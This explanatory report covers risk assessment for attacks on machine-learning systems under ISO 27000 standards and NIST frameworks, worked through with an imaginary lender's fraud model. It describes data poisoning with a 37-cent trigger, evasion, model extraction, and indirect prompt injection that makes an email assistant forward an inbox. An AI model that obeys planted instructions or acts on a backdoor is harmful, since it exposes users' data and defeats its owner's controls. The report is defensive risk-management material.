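# Assessing attacks on machine learning alongside conventional cybersecurity risks

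## Risk, damage and the attacks specific to machine learning

In machine learning, a training procedure derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The resulting program is called a model. Banks use models to flag fraudulent payments, mail providers use them to filter spam, and many firms now use large language models, which read and write text, in their customer-service chats. Attackers can exploit the way such models learn, and the study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The same organisations also face conventional threats, which don't depend on the target using machine learning. Examples include password theft and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

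A security manager usually has to pay for protection against both conventional attacks and attacks on machine learning from one budget. For example, a lender might retrain its fraud model every month on recent payments. Its security manager could spend next year's budget on faster backups, to recover sooner from ransomware, or on analysts to check the training data, to make it harder for a criminal to teach the model that a certain kind of theft is normal. The two purchases have almost nothing technical in common, so the manager has to compare the attacks by how often each is likely to happen and how much harm it would do.

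### The vocabulary of risk

*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) applies terms from the ISO 27000 series, the international standards for information security, to machine learning models. An asset is anything that has value to the organisation and therefore needs protection. The lender's assets include the payments database, the servers, the fraud model and the labelled payments used to train it. A threat is a potential cause of harm to an asset, such as a ransomware gang or a fraudster with a few dozen accounts. A vulnerability is a weakness in the asset that a threat can exploit, and it does no damage by itself. Examples include a missing security patch on a server and a retraining process's assumption that every undisputed payment is honest.

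Likelihood is how often an event is expected in a stated period, expressed as a frequency per year or on a rating scale. Damage, which the standards call "impact" or "consequence", is the loss the event causes. Risk is the combination of likelihood and damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its general guide to risk assessment on threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. A countermeasure, which the standards call a control, is anything that lowers the likelihood or the damage. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the countermeasures are in place.

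People often mistake a vulnerability for a risk. The mistake is easy to make with attacks on models because so much of the evidence comes from laboratories. Researchers who fool an image classifier have shown that it has a vulnerability, but their experiment usually doesn't show how often anyone will exploit it against a particular owner or how much damage that would do.

Security specialists also classify harm by which property of information is lost. NIST's *FIPS 199*, a standard for US federal agencies, defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as the disruption of access to information or to a system. Ransomware causes a loss of availability, and also a loss of confidentiality if the attackers copy the files before encrypting them.

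The conventional definition of integrity fits models badly. A fraudster who disguises a payment so that the fraud model passes it has modified nothing that belongs to the lender, including the model's file. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2e2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on models, uses a wider definition, under which an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants. It also uses "privacy" where conventional taxonomies use "confidentiality", and applies the word to both the model's secrets and those of the people in its training data.

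### Four treatments of a risk

An organisation can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. Reducing a risk requires a countermeasure. The lender could screen new training data, which makes poisoning less likely to succeed, or hold every payment above a fixed sum for a human check, which limits the damage if it does. Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it. For example, a lender that had planned a chatbot with access to customers' accounts might instead launch one that answers only general questions. Transferring a risk moves the cost to someone else, through insurance or a contract under which the supplier of a bought-in model pays for losses from a hidden flaw. Transfer suits mostly financial damage, because no contract can recall leaked customer records.

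Acceptance is a decision to bear the risk as it stands. If a model only sorts internal mail by department, the manager may reasonably spend nothing on defending it and note in the risk register that someone could fool it. The register is the organisation's list of risks, with the estimates, owner and treatment of each. Most treatments also involve accepting some residual risk, since a countermeasure rarely removes the risk entirely. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a tolerable level of risk because they consider it too dependent on the application.

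### How attackers exploit models

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive models, which return a label or a number, from generative models, which produce text or images. Within each group, it classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Attacks range from white-box, in which the attacker knows the model's full details, to black-box, in which the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because attackers can use the same interfaces as ordinary customers.

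An evasion attack compromises a trained model's integrity by altering an input so that the model misjudges it. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small changes to the input shift the model's output most, and can often fool an image classifier with changes no human would notice. Without that access, the attacker can probe the model with queries (recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000) or develop the attack on a substitute model and then try it on the target, where it often works too. Criminals may not need these techniques. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

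Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker needs control over some of the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) or the code that trains it. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance until it is unusable, which is a loss of availability. Other poisoning changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs, which violates integrity and is much harder to notice. A backdoor is a refined form of this targeted poisoning, in which the model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger. The fraudster with a few dozen accounts, for example, might make hundreds of small payments that all end in 37 cents and dispute none of them. If the next retraining leads the lender's model to classify such payments as honest, later thefts that end in 37 cents may pass. The attacker has to act twice, first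 to plant the trigger and then to use it, possibly months later.

Vassilev and colleagues regard poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world because control over training data is hard to get. In the cases they document, the systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016; attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. Outsiders cannot poison a model this way if its owner trains it once on internal records, but the owner may still buy a poisoned model from a supplier. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in a pre-trained model can survive the buyer's further training.

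Model extraction requires only the ability to send queries. The attacker uses the model's answers to train a copy or, in some cases, to work out parameters algebraically. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. But a fraudster with a copy that agrees with the lender's model on most payments could test disguised payments against it, unobserved, until one passed. Extraction violates confidentiality (privacy, in NIST's terms), and much of its danger comes from such follow-on attacks.

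A privacy attack, as this report uses the term, breaches the confidentiality of the training data. Training minimises a model's error on the records it learns from, so the model tends to make smaller errors on those records than on new ones. An attacker who already has a person's record can submit it, estimate the error and infer from a low value that the record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, the attacker learns that the person has the disease. Other privacy attacks recover the content of records, or facts about the whole dataset such as the share of people with some sensitive attribute. Language models can leak data more directly, because a user who types the opening words of a memorised passage may get the rest of it, including email addresses and telephone numbers.

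Prompt injection exploits the design of language models, which receive the developer's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind decades of SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into web forms. In direct injection the attacker is the user and types the instructions, while in indirect injection the attacker plants them in something the model will read on another person's behalf. For example, a customer's email assistant might open a message containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and comply, which would breach confidentiality. Injected text can also falsify a summary, which harms integrity, or send the model into a long, pointless task, which harms availability. The danger grows with agents, programs that let a language model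 call tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it take actions with those tools.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a separate category, misuse enablement, for the one attacker goal that lies outside the three properties. The attacker wants a model to produce harmful material that its owner has trained it to refuse. The owner's data may be untouched, and the victims may be people the owner has never dealt with.

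Most other harm to a model can also result from a conventional attack. Kawamoto and colleagues list the kinds of damage to a system that uses machine learning and, for each, the machine-learning-specific and conventional threats that can cause it. A competitor can obtain a model by querying it or by breaking into the server and taking the file, so a manager who protects the model only against queries leaves it open to theft if the server is poorly secured. A malfunction may come from an evasion attack or from tampering with the software around the model. An attacker can exhaust the system's computing power by sending the model inputs that need unusually heavy computation or by flooding the server with traffic.

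### Why a patch rarely settles the matter

An engineer can usually fix a security flaw in a conventional program by correcting the faulty lines and sending every customer the correction. A model has no such lines to correct because its behaviour comes from parameters set by training, often many millions of them. An auditor cannot find a backdoor by reading these parameters as a programmer might by reading source code. Defenders have tried to remove the weakness through training, with little success. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and how another group circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to each. In 2023, Kawamoto and colleagues knew of no learning algorithm that produced models which behave correctly on all adversarial examples, and the 2025 taxonomy still lists designing accurate models that resist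 evasion as an open problem.

Testing cannot cover every input. A fraud model that reads only 20 fields, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and a machine that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. Most conventional software cannot be tested exhaustively either, so the difference is one of degree. But a programmer who fixes a fault can often explain why the whole class of inputs that triggered it is now harmless, which a model's developer can seldom do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. They also warn that evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could find. Testing is still useful because it closes off the easier attacks and increases the effort an attacker needs.

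Repairs to a model can also make it less accurate. The best-known defence against evasion, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. This makes the model harder to fool, but it takes a good deal of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. For the lender, lower accuracy means that more thefts get through or more honest customers have their cards declined every day, even if nobody ever attacks the model. Differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single record can influence a model much, also tends to reduce accuracy. It limits what an attacker can learn about individuals in the training data but gives no guarantee against model extraction. There is usually no mathematically best balance between accuracy and resistance to attack, so the organisation has to choose one.

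Some of the damage from these attacks can be contained. Routine accuracy measurements reveal poisoning that degrades a whole model, and engineers who find a backdoor can often remove it by retraining. Many useful countermeasures change the system around the model rather than the model itself. The lender can restrict who may query the fraud model and how often, record where each batch of training data came from, and require a person to approve large payments. For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume the attack is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text, and limit what the model can then do. For example, an email assistant without permission to send messages cannot forward an inbox, even if an email it reads contains instructions to do so.

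## How the ISO 27000 standards run a risk assessment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the ISO 27000 series. ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO, 2022) sets the requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to protect its information and check that the protection works. The requirements apply to organisations of any size or type. To claim conformity, an organisation must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, including the risk assessment in clause 6.

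Three other standards support ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27002 describes countermeasures, ISO/IEC 27004 deals with measurement, and ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on managing risk. Because this guidance is not mandatory, a lender can ignore 27005 and still conform to 27001, provided it meets 27001's requirements some other way.

ISO/IEC 27000 used to define the terms for the whole series. In July 2026 ISO (2026) replaced it with a sixth edition that gives an overview of the series and is "no longer a terminology document". The security consultancy IsecT counted 65 definitions removed and 12 remaining (*Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, 2026). But 27001 and 27005 both still refer readers to 27000 for their terms, and both specify that an undated reference means the latest edition. The gap does little harm to risk assessment, because 27005 has its own set of definitions (ISO, 2022).

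Those definitions are broad. Risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", a phrase that IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27005* calls somewhat unhelpful. The definition of the *level* of risk is easier to apply because it combines an event's consequences with their likelihood. An assessor may measure or judge likelihood, and can express it as a probability, a frequency over a period or a general description.

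### Scope and criteria

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO 27001 covers risk assessment, and clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The poisoning of the lender's fraud model shows how both apply to an attack on machine learning. The lender and its figures are imaginary. The fraudster plants the backdoor by making small, undisputed payments ending in 37 cents, then uses stolen card details to make larger payments with the same ending.

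Before the assessment starts, the lender has to define the boundaries of its management system. ISO requires it to consider its legal and contractual obligations and the points where its work depends on other organisations. If the lender includes its servers and payments database but leaves out the retraining process, the assessment will miss the poisoning risk. The assessment can also miss this risk if an outside firm prepares the training data and the lender doesn't consider that work its responsibility.

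Next the lender sets its risk criteria, which must include rules for accepting risks and for carrying out assessments. Suppose it adopts three bands for likelihood: "rare" for events expected less than once in ten years, "occasional" for once every one to ten years, and "frequent" for anything more common. It also adopts three for damage: "minor" up to $50,000, "serious" up to $1 million, and "severe" above that. Under its acceptance rule, the person responsible for a risk may accept minor damage at any likelihood but serious damage only if the event is rare, and any risk of severe damage goes to the board.

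The lender chose every number in that paragraph, but ISO does require repeated assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This matters for machine learning because data scientists and network engineers tend to describe danger differently. If the data scientists rate poisoning by how easily they can make it work in a test, while the engineers rate ransomware by how often it hits similar firms, nobody can compare the two ratings. Both teams have to use the same bands with the same meanings.

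### Two ways to identify a risk

The lender must then identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information within the scope. An assessor can easily overlook poisoning, because the fraudster's small payments are real and the lender records each one correctly. The harm comes from the pattern the model learns from all of them together. An assessor who takes "integrity" to mean "no unauthorised changes" will miss the attack, but NIST's wider definition covers it.

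The 2022 edition of 27005 contrasts two approaches to identifying risks, which the training and certification company PECB explains in its own *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*. The event-based approach starts at a high level, with the people or things that could cause harm, what they are after, and how the organisation's interested parties would be affected. The lender might begin with a criminal ring that wants stolen cards to work, then list how the ring could achieve this: by disguising the payments, bribing an analyst or corrupting the training data. PECB considers this approach best for getting a broad view of the threats and judging how severe a scenario would be.

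In the asset-based approach, the lender starts with its assets and identifies the threats to each one and its vulnerabilities. Here the asset is the set of labelled payments, the threat is a fraudster who can add to it, and the vulnerability is a retraining process that treats every undisputed payment as honest. This detail lets the lender estimate how likely an attack is and see where a countermeasure would fit.

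Either approach can miss poisoning. People meeting to discuss criminal rings will list it only if one of them knows it is possible, and people reviewing assets will find it only if their inventory includes training data, which many inventories of servers and databases would not. Using both approaches takes more time, but both can contribute to the same risk scenario, which is 27005's term for the sequence of events that leads from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. The lender's scenario runs from the opening of the accounts through the small payments and the retraining to the thefts. Writing it out also shows four points at which the lender could interrupt the attack.

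Every risk also needs an owner, which ISO defines as a person or entity with accountability for the risk and authority to manage it. The head of data science controls the retraining, but the fraud department bears the losses. The lender makes the head of fraud the owner and gives her the power to delay a retraining, because she would otherwise be accountable for a risk she had no authority to manage.

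### From consequences to a priority

To analyse a risk, the lender assesses what would follow if it materialised and its "realistic likelihood", then determines the level of risk from the two. According to PECB, 27005 recognises qualitative analysis (using words or categories), quantitative analysis (using numbers) and, since 2022, a semiquantitative technique that falls between them. The lender's bands are semiquantitative, since each has a word as its label and numbers as its limits.

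To estimate the damage, the analysts suppose that 400 thefts averaging $500 would get through before anyone noticed the common ending, for a loss of $200,000. They add $50,000 for the investigation and for retraining the model, and the total of $250,000 falls in the "serious" band. The definitions in 27005 include a warning that consequences can escalate through cascading effects, as they can when a model is retrained on its own mistakes. Some victims will not yet have disputed the thefts when the next month's training data is collected. Those thefts enter the data as honest payments and strengthen the backdoor, so a slow response could cost far more than the first estimate.

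Because the likelihood must be realistic, a success rate from a laboratory is not enough. The lender needs to know how often a criminal will make the attempt, whether the planted payments will get into the training data, and whether the resulting backdoor will last long enough to be useful. The lender has never seen such an attempt, but it has encountered rings that open accounts in bulk. Its analysts estimate one successful attack about every five years, which makes the risk "occasional". The definition of likelihood permits this kind of judgement, and the lender should record it as one.

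The last step of the assessment compares the results with the criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Poisoning is serious and occasional, so under the acceptance rule the head of fraud cannot leave it untreated. The lender rates ransomware as severe and occasional, so it ranks above poisoning. Two risks are easy to rank when one is more damaging and at least as likely. Ranking is harder when one risk is rare but severe and the other is frequent but minor, and flaws in rating scales can then put them in the wrong order.

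If an assessment leaves the lender without enough information to decide, ISO recommends another round with a changed scope, outside expertise or better data. This suits poisoning well because some of the uncertainty is easy to reduce. The data scientists could plant harmless test payments in a copy of the training data and find out how many it takes to change the model's answers. If 50 are enough, an attacker would need no more than a few dozen accounts, but if it takes 50,000, the lender can move the risk down the list. The lender would still not know how many criminals intend to try.

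### Treatment and the check against Annex A

Under clause 6.1.3, an organisation first chooses how to treat the risk. The lender could avoid it by no longer retraining on customers' payments, but the model would then fall behind as fraud changes. Insurance might share the cost. The lender decides to reduce the risk instead, and must then determine *all* the countermeasures needed to do so. ISO lets organisations design their own countermeasures or take them from any source.

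The head of fraud and the data scientists choose three measures. They will exclude accounts less than six months old from the training data, so a ring has to keep its accounts alive longer before they are useful. Staff will examine any group of disputed payments that share an unusual feature, which should expose the 37-cent pattern sooner. The engineers will also keep earlier models and their training data so they can return to a clean version within a day.

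Under the first of these countermeasures, the model will learn less about how new customers behave and may decline more of their honest payments. On a busy day, those declines might matter more than the poisoning. ISO notes that treatment can create new risks or change existing ones, so the lender should assess this risk too.

After choosing countermeasures based on its risks, the lender compares them with Annex A, the list of possible countermeasures at the back of 27001, to verify that it has omitted nothing necessary. ISO aligned the annex with 27002, the standard that describes countermeasures. Choosing countermeasures first matters because a firm that starts from Annex A may end up with a long list of protections without knowing which of its risks they reduce.

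Comparing its controls with Annex A could remind the lender of a general protection it forgot, but it can't show that the three measures against poisoning are enough. The previous edition of 27001 described the annex as a comprehensive list, but the 2022 edition drops that word, and ISO adds that the list is not exhaustive. In its account of 27005, IsecT also describes the annex as incomplete. It says organisations can check the controls for relevance to the risks they have identified, and sees this check as another way to explore risks, alongside the event-based and asset-based approaches.

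The lender records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary countermeasures, the justification for including each one, and whether the organisation has implemented it. It also gives the reason for leaving out any countermeasure in Annex A. The lender's own inventions belong in it as much as anything taken from the annex, so its entries for poisoning might look like this:

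| Countermeasure | Justification | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude accounts under six months old from training data | Makes it slower and costlier to plant payments | Yes |
| Examine disputed payments that share an unusual feature | Shortens the time during which thefts get through | No, planned for March |
| Keep earlier models and their training data | Lets engineers restore a clean model within a day | Yes |

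An auditor who reads this table can ask to see the stored models. The table doesn't show whether excluding new accounts would stop a patient criminal, and 27005 includes a reminder that a countermeasure may not work as its owner assumes.

Finally, the lender writes a treatment plan, and the head of fraud has to approve it and accept the residual risk. The analysts now expect a successful attack less than once in ten years, which moves the risk into the "rare" band, where she may accept serious damage. But residual risk can also include risks that nobody has identified. For example, if a criminal planted a backdoor last year, excluding new accounts from future training data will not remove it from the model already in use.

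The assessment has to be repeated, and ISO distinguishes two cycles for this. The longer, strategic cycle follows changes in the organisation's overall circumstances, and the shorter, operational cycle reviews individual scenarios and their treatment. A new supplier of training data would be a sensible reason to review the poisoning scenario. The lender also has to decide how much checking each routine monthly retraining needs, since it changes the model even though the software and servers stay the same.

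### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

On 14 October 2026 ISO (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, the first standard in the series devoted to attacks on AI systems. It covers security threats specific to these systems throughout their life cycle, the consequences of those threats, and ways to detect and mitigate them. It applies to organisations that develop AI systems and to those that only use them.

According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft, prompt injection and attacks that reveal training data. It spends about a page on each, describing the threat, discussing its potential consequences and advising on detection and mitigation. One annex maps the attacks to the assets they affect and to stages of the system's life cycle, and another covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks.

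The new standard should help the lender most with identification. An assessor who has never heard of poisoning can find it in the list, and she should see from the map of assets that training data belongs in the inventory. The discussion of consequences can help the analysts decide what to count as damage, and the advice on mitigation adds countermeasures beyond those in Annex A.

However, IsecT observes that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely disregards accidents and insiders. An engineer who mistakenly loads a wrongly labelled batch of payments could do as much damage as the fraudster, and a disgruntled data scientist could poison the model without needing a few dozen accounts. The lender would have to find those risks through the general procedure in 27001 and 27005.

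ISO's public text does not show whether 27090 contains a method for estimating likelihood or damage. The published scope mentions consequences but not how to estimate their size, and it does not mention likelihood. None of the main clause titles that IsecT lists refers to estimation. The body of the standard could still contain a method, but a buyer has no reason to expect one based on the scope and titles.

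A related draft, ISO/IEC 27091, will deal with privacy risks in AI systems. ISO describes it as establishing "mechanisms to evaluate the consequences of and treat such risks". This description of the scope does not mention likelihood either, although IsecT reports that one of the draft's main clauses outlines the usual sequence of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks.

Two standards outside the 27000 series cover AI more broadly. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing an organisation's AI systems, much as 27001 does for information security, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management. Both include harms that don't result from attacks, such as unfair decisions, so the lender might use them to check whether its fraud model wrongly declines some groups of customers more often than others.

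### What the standards leave to the organisation

ISO prescribes the steps of the assessment but not the scale for measuring the results. The annex to ISO 27005 gives examples of criteria and techniques, but ISO labels it "informative", meaning it contains no requirements. ISO requires an organisation's own repeated assessments to produce comparable results, but this does not make one firm's ratings comparable with another's.

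Suppose a second lender defines "rare" as less than once in three years. Its analysts, like the first lender's, expect poisoning to succeed about once in five years and cost $250,000. Under the same acceptance rule, the second lender may accept the risk and spend nothing, while the first must treat it. Both can conform to ISO 27001. A customer or insurer can therefore infer from a firm's certificate that it has a procedure, but not how much risk it accepts.

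A firm can make this choice less arbitrary by using a scale it already has. PECB notes that the 2022 edition of 27005 emphasises alignment with an organisation's other approaches to risk. A lender, for example, usually sorts its operational losses into monetary bands. If it uses the same bands for ransomware and poisoning, its board can compare both with a fire at the data centre.

The standards require a realistic likelihood for every risk but give no figures for how often ransomware strikes a lender or how often anyone poisons a fraud model. The lender can estimate the likelihood of ransomware from its own incident records and the experience of similar firms. For poisoning, it has only a few encounters with rings that opened accounts in bulk, none of which is known to have tried to poison the model.

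## How the NIST frameworks set priorities for AI systems

The lender's analysts estimated that poisoning would succeed about once every five years, but the figure doesn't show how they reached it. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually called SP 800-30, explains how to build such an estimate from parts. NIST wrote the guide for US federal agencies, and private organisations may use it voluntarily. It doesn't require a particular method or level of detail, and it warns that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement".

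### The attempt and the harm

Under SP 800-30, analysts estimate likelihood in three steps. They assess how likely someone is to attempt the attack within a stated period, then how likely an attempt is to do harm, and then combine the two into an overall likelihood. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. The analyst estimates how often attackers will try this and how likely an attempt is to take the site down.

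Some of NIST's terms are confusing, according to an article from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a rival method. The second step is easy to misread because NIST calls it the likelihood that an event results in "adverse impacts". This likelihood does not reflect the size of the loss, which the analyst rates separately. A theft of $5 and a theft of $5 million both count as adverse impacts.

NIST suggests judging whether someone will attempt an attack by looking at the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. For accidents, analysts use historical records instead. Whether an attempt does harm depends on the organisation's vulnerabilities, its existing countermeasures, and what NIST calls predisposing conditions. These are features of an organisation that make harm more or less likely once an event starts. NIST's examples include a building in a flood-prone region and a computer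 with no network connection. A fraud model that learns only from records no customer can influence is similarly less exposed to poisoning.

Laboratory results on attacks against machine learning inform the second step, which estimates how likely an attack is to cause harm once someone attempts it. An analyst who enters a 90% laboratory success rate in the risk register as the likelihood of an attack has skipped the first step, which estimates how likely anyone is to attempt it.

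### Poisoning, step by step

Suppose the lender's analysts apply the three steps to the risk of the poisoning attack in the coming year. A criminal ring has the intent, since it profits if stolen cards work. It probably also has the capability, because the lender has already caught rings opening accounts in bulk. But the analysts have no sign that any ring has singled out the lender's training data. They settle on a 50% chance of an attempt and note in the register that this is little better than a guess.

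They have better evidence for the second step. The data scientists planted harmless test payments in a copy of the training data, and the pattern changed the model's answers in six trials out of ten. The fraud team expects to notice one ring in three before the next retraining. An attempt succeeds if the ring goes unnoticed and the pattern changes the model's answers, so the chance of success is about two-thirds of 60%, or 40%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of an attempt gives 20% for the year, which matches the original estimate of once in five years.

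Many organisations would do this with words instead of percentages. NIST mentions a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high" and gives 0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100 as example numerical bins. If the lender treated those scores as percentages, the chance of an attempt (50) and the chance of harm (40) would both be "moderate", but their product (20) would be "low". An analyst who had only the words might reasonably combine two moderates into another moderate and overstate the risk. NIST recommends combining ratings with tables or other well-defined functions because they make results easier to repeat. But its risk model doesn't specify an algorithm, so anyone who adopts a table also has to check what rating it gives for two moderates.

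The labels can mislead in another way. A 20% chance is "low" on the five-level scale but "occasional" on the lender's own, where it was high enough to require treatment. The lender does better to keep its own bands. It also has a rule for combining them with damage, since the acceptance rule it set under ISO 27001 works as a table:

| Likelihood | Minor damage | Serious damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
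| Frequent | Owner may accept | Treat | Board decides |
| Occasional | Owner may accept | Treat | Board decides |
| Rare | Owner may accept | Owner may accept | Board decides |

Poisoning, at $250,000 and once in five years, falls in the middle cell. Separating the chance that an attack succeeds from its overall likelihood shows how effective a countermeasure would have to be. If excluding accounts under six months old from the training data cuts the chance of success from 40% to 15%, the overall likelihood drops to 7.5% a year, or about once in 13 years, which moves the risk to the bottom row.

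Ransomware can have the same overall likelihood for quite different reasons. NIST lets analysts use an attack's frequency if it is almost certain to occur in the period, and a lender can expect a steady stream of attempts to install malicious software on its computers. If there are 50 serious attempts a year and each has a 0.4% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks is again 0.2 a year.

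### Guesses inside the calculation

According to NIST, numerical assessments best support comparisons of cost and benefit, but they lose much of their rigour "when subjective determinations are buried" within them. The lender's 50% is one such determination. NIST suggests giving ranges instead of single values when uncertainty is large, and the split makes it easy to see which range matters.

If a ring might attempt poisoning anywhere from once a year to once in ten years, the overall likelihood ranges from once in two and a half years to once in 25. Under the acceptance rule, the lender must treat the risk at the higher likelihood, which is rated occasional, but may accept it at the lower one, which is rated rare. If the analysts instead hold attempts at 50% a year and vary the chance of success between 30% and 50%, the overall likelihood ranges from once in seven years to once in four,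 and the rating is always occasional. More laboratory trials would therefore do little to settle the decision, but better information about how often criminals attempt poisoning might.

Attackers also change their behavior in response to countermeasures, which NIST calls threat shifting. A ring faced with the six-month rule could wait longer, buy older accounts, move to another lender, or give up on poisoning and disguise its payments. The last option would move some of the risk to another line of the register, so the analysts should revisit their estimate for evasion attacks before they claim the full benefit of the rule. Estimates of flood risk don't need this correction because floods don't adapt to countermeasures.

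The ISO guidance describes approaches to risk assessment that begin with events or with assets. NIST has counterparts to both and adds a third, which begins with known weaknesses and looks for events that could exploit them. This approach comes naturally to readers of machine learning research, because so much of that research reports new weaknesses. NIST cautions that any single starting point can lead an assessor to miss some risks, and recommends using a second as a check. For instance, a team that began with a list of published attacks on models might never consider that an analyst could be bribed.

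Finally, risks can be linked. For separate events, NIST treats the worst-case impact as a ceiling on the overall risk, but the risk may exceed that ceiling if several events happen together or one keeps recurring. For example, a criminal with one stolen administrator's password could encrypt the payments database and alter the training data in the same week. Recording these as two independent entries in the risk register would understate their combined impact.

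### A framework of outcomes

While SP 800-30 describes how to estimate a risk, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 describes what an organisation's security work should achieve. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. The framework is voluntary and has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST divides each function into categories and the categories into 106 subcategories, each of which is a single outcome, such as an up-to-date inventory of software.

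The risk assessment category (ID.RA) is part of NIST's Identify function. Three of its outcomes cover most of what the lender has done so far. Under ID.RA-04, an organisation identifies and records the likelihood and impact of threats exploiting its vulnerabilities. Under ID.RA-05, it uses those findings to understand its inherent risk, which is the risk before countermeasures, and to decide which responses come first. Under ID.RA-06, it chooses, plans and tracks the responses.

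None of these outcomes specifies how to calculate risk. The lender's percentages would satisfy ID.RA-04, but as it is worded, so would a line in the register that read "unlikely, but costly". Outcome GV.RM-06, in the Govern function, calls for "a standardized method for calculating, documenting, categorizing, and prioritizing cybersecurity risks", but the organisation has to find that method itself. SP 800-30 and the procedure in ISO/IEC 27005 are obvious candidates.

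This makes the framework easy to combine with other standards. But as with an ISO certificate, if a supplier claims to have achieved ID.RA-05, the lender can infer only that the supplier ranks its risks, not how.

A NIST "community profile" is a version of the framework that sets priorities for organisations with shared interests. When NIST announced the draft profile for AI in December 2025, it said it had published profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others.

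### The draft Cyber AI Profile

Megas and colleagues assume that the reader already has a security programme and needs to know what AI changes. They sort those changes into three focus areas.

Secure is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including the models, the training data and the suppliers of both. Defend is about using AI for security work, such as sorting real threats from the thousands of alerts that monitoring software produces. Thwart is about defending against attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails, fake a manager's voice or search for software flaws.

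The attacks on models described earlier fall mainly under Secure. They can also fall under Defend, because a security tool that learns from network traffic is itself a model, and an intruder can train it to ignore him. In an example from the draft, the intruder repeatedly sets off the tool's alarm while the network keeps running normally, until the tool learns to treat his behaviour as a false alarm. Thwart mostly covers conventional threats that AI makes faster, cheaper or easier to mount, which belong in the lender's estimates for ransomware and password theft.

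The draft gives each of the 106 subcategories a proposed priority in each focus area, usually with a few sentences of advice. A "1" marks high-priority outcomes, which an organisation should typically address first with the resources it has. A "2" marks moderate-priority outcomes, which come next. A "3" marks foundational outcomes, which are generally important but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues stress that foundational does not mean low priority, and that every subcategory deserves consideration.

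The first seven risk assessment outcomes have these priorities:

| Subcategory | Outcome, in brief | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-01 | Identify and record vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-02 | Receive threat intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ID.RA-03 | Identify and record threats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-04 | Identify and record likelihoods and impacts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-05 | Use them to understand risk and rank responses | 3 | 2 | 2 |
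| ID.RA-06 | Choose, plan and track responses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ID.RA-07 | Manage changes and exceptions | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the Secure column, the high priorities all involve identifying what could go wrong. The advice for ID.RA-04 lists adversarial inputs, data leakage, data poisoning, feedback loops that amplify errors, and concept drift, in which the world changes until a model's training no longer fits it. The last two can happen without an attacker, so a risk register that covers only attacks would omit them. For ID.RA-02, Megas and colleagues recommend reading academic publications, where new ways to manipulate language models tend to appear before they reach the usual sources of security news.

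ID.RA-07 applies directly to the lender's monthly retraining. According to the draft, even a small change to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can predict, and the only way to learn the effect may be to make the change and test the result. The lender would have to test each retrained model before deploying it and record the data used to train it.

### Where ordinary practice is enough

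For ID.RA-05 and ID.RA-06, the Secure column contains only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Megas and colleagues use this phrase where they found no considerations unique to the focus area, so the security programme's existing practices are sufficient for AI systems.

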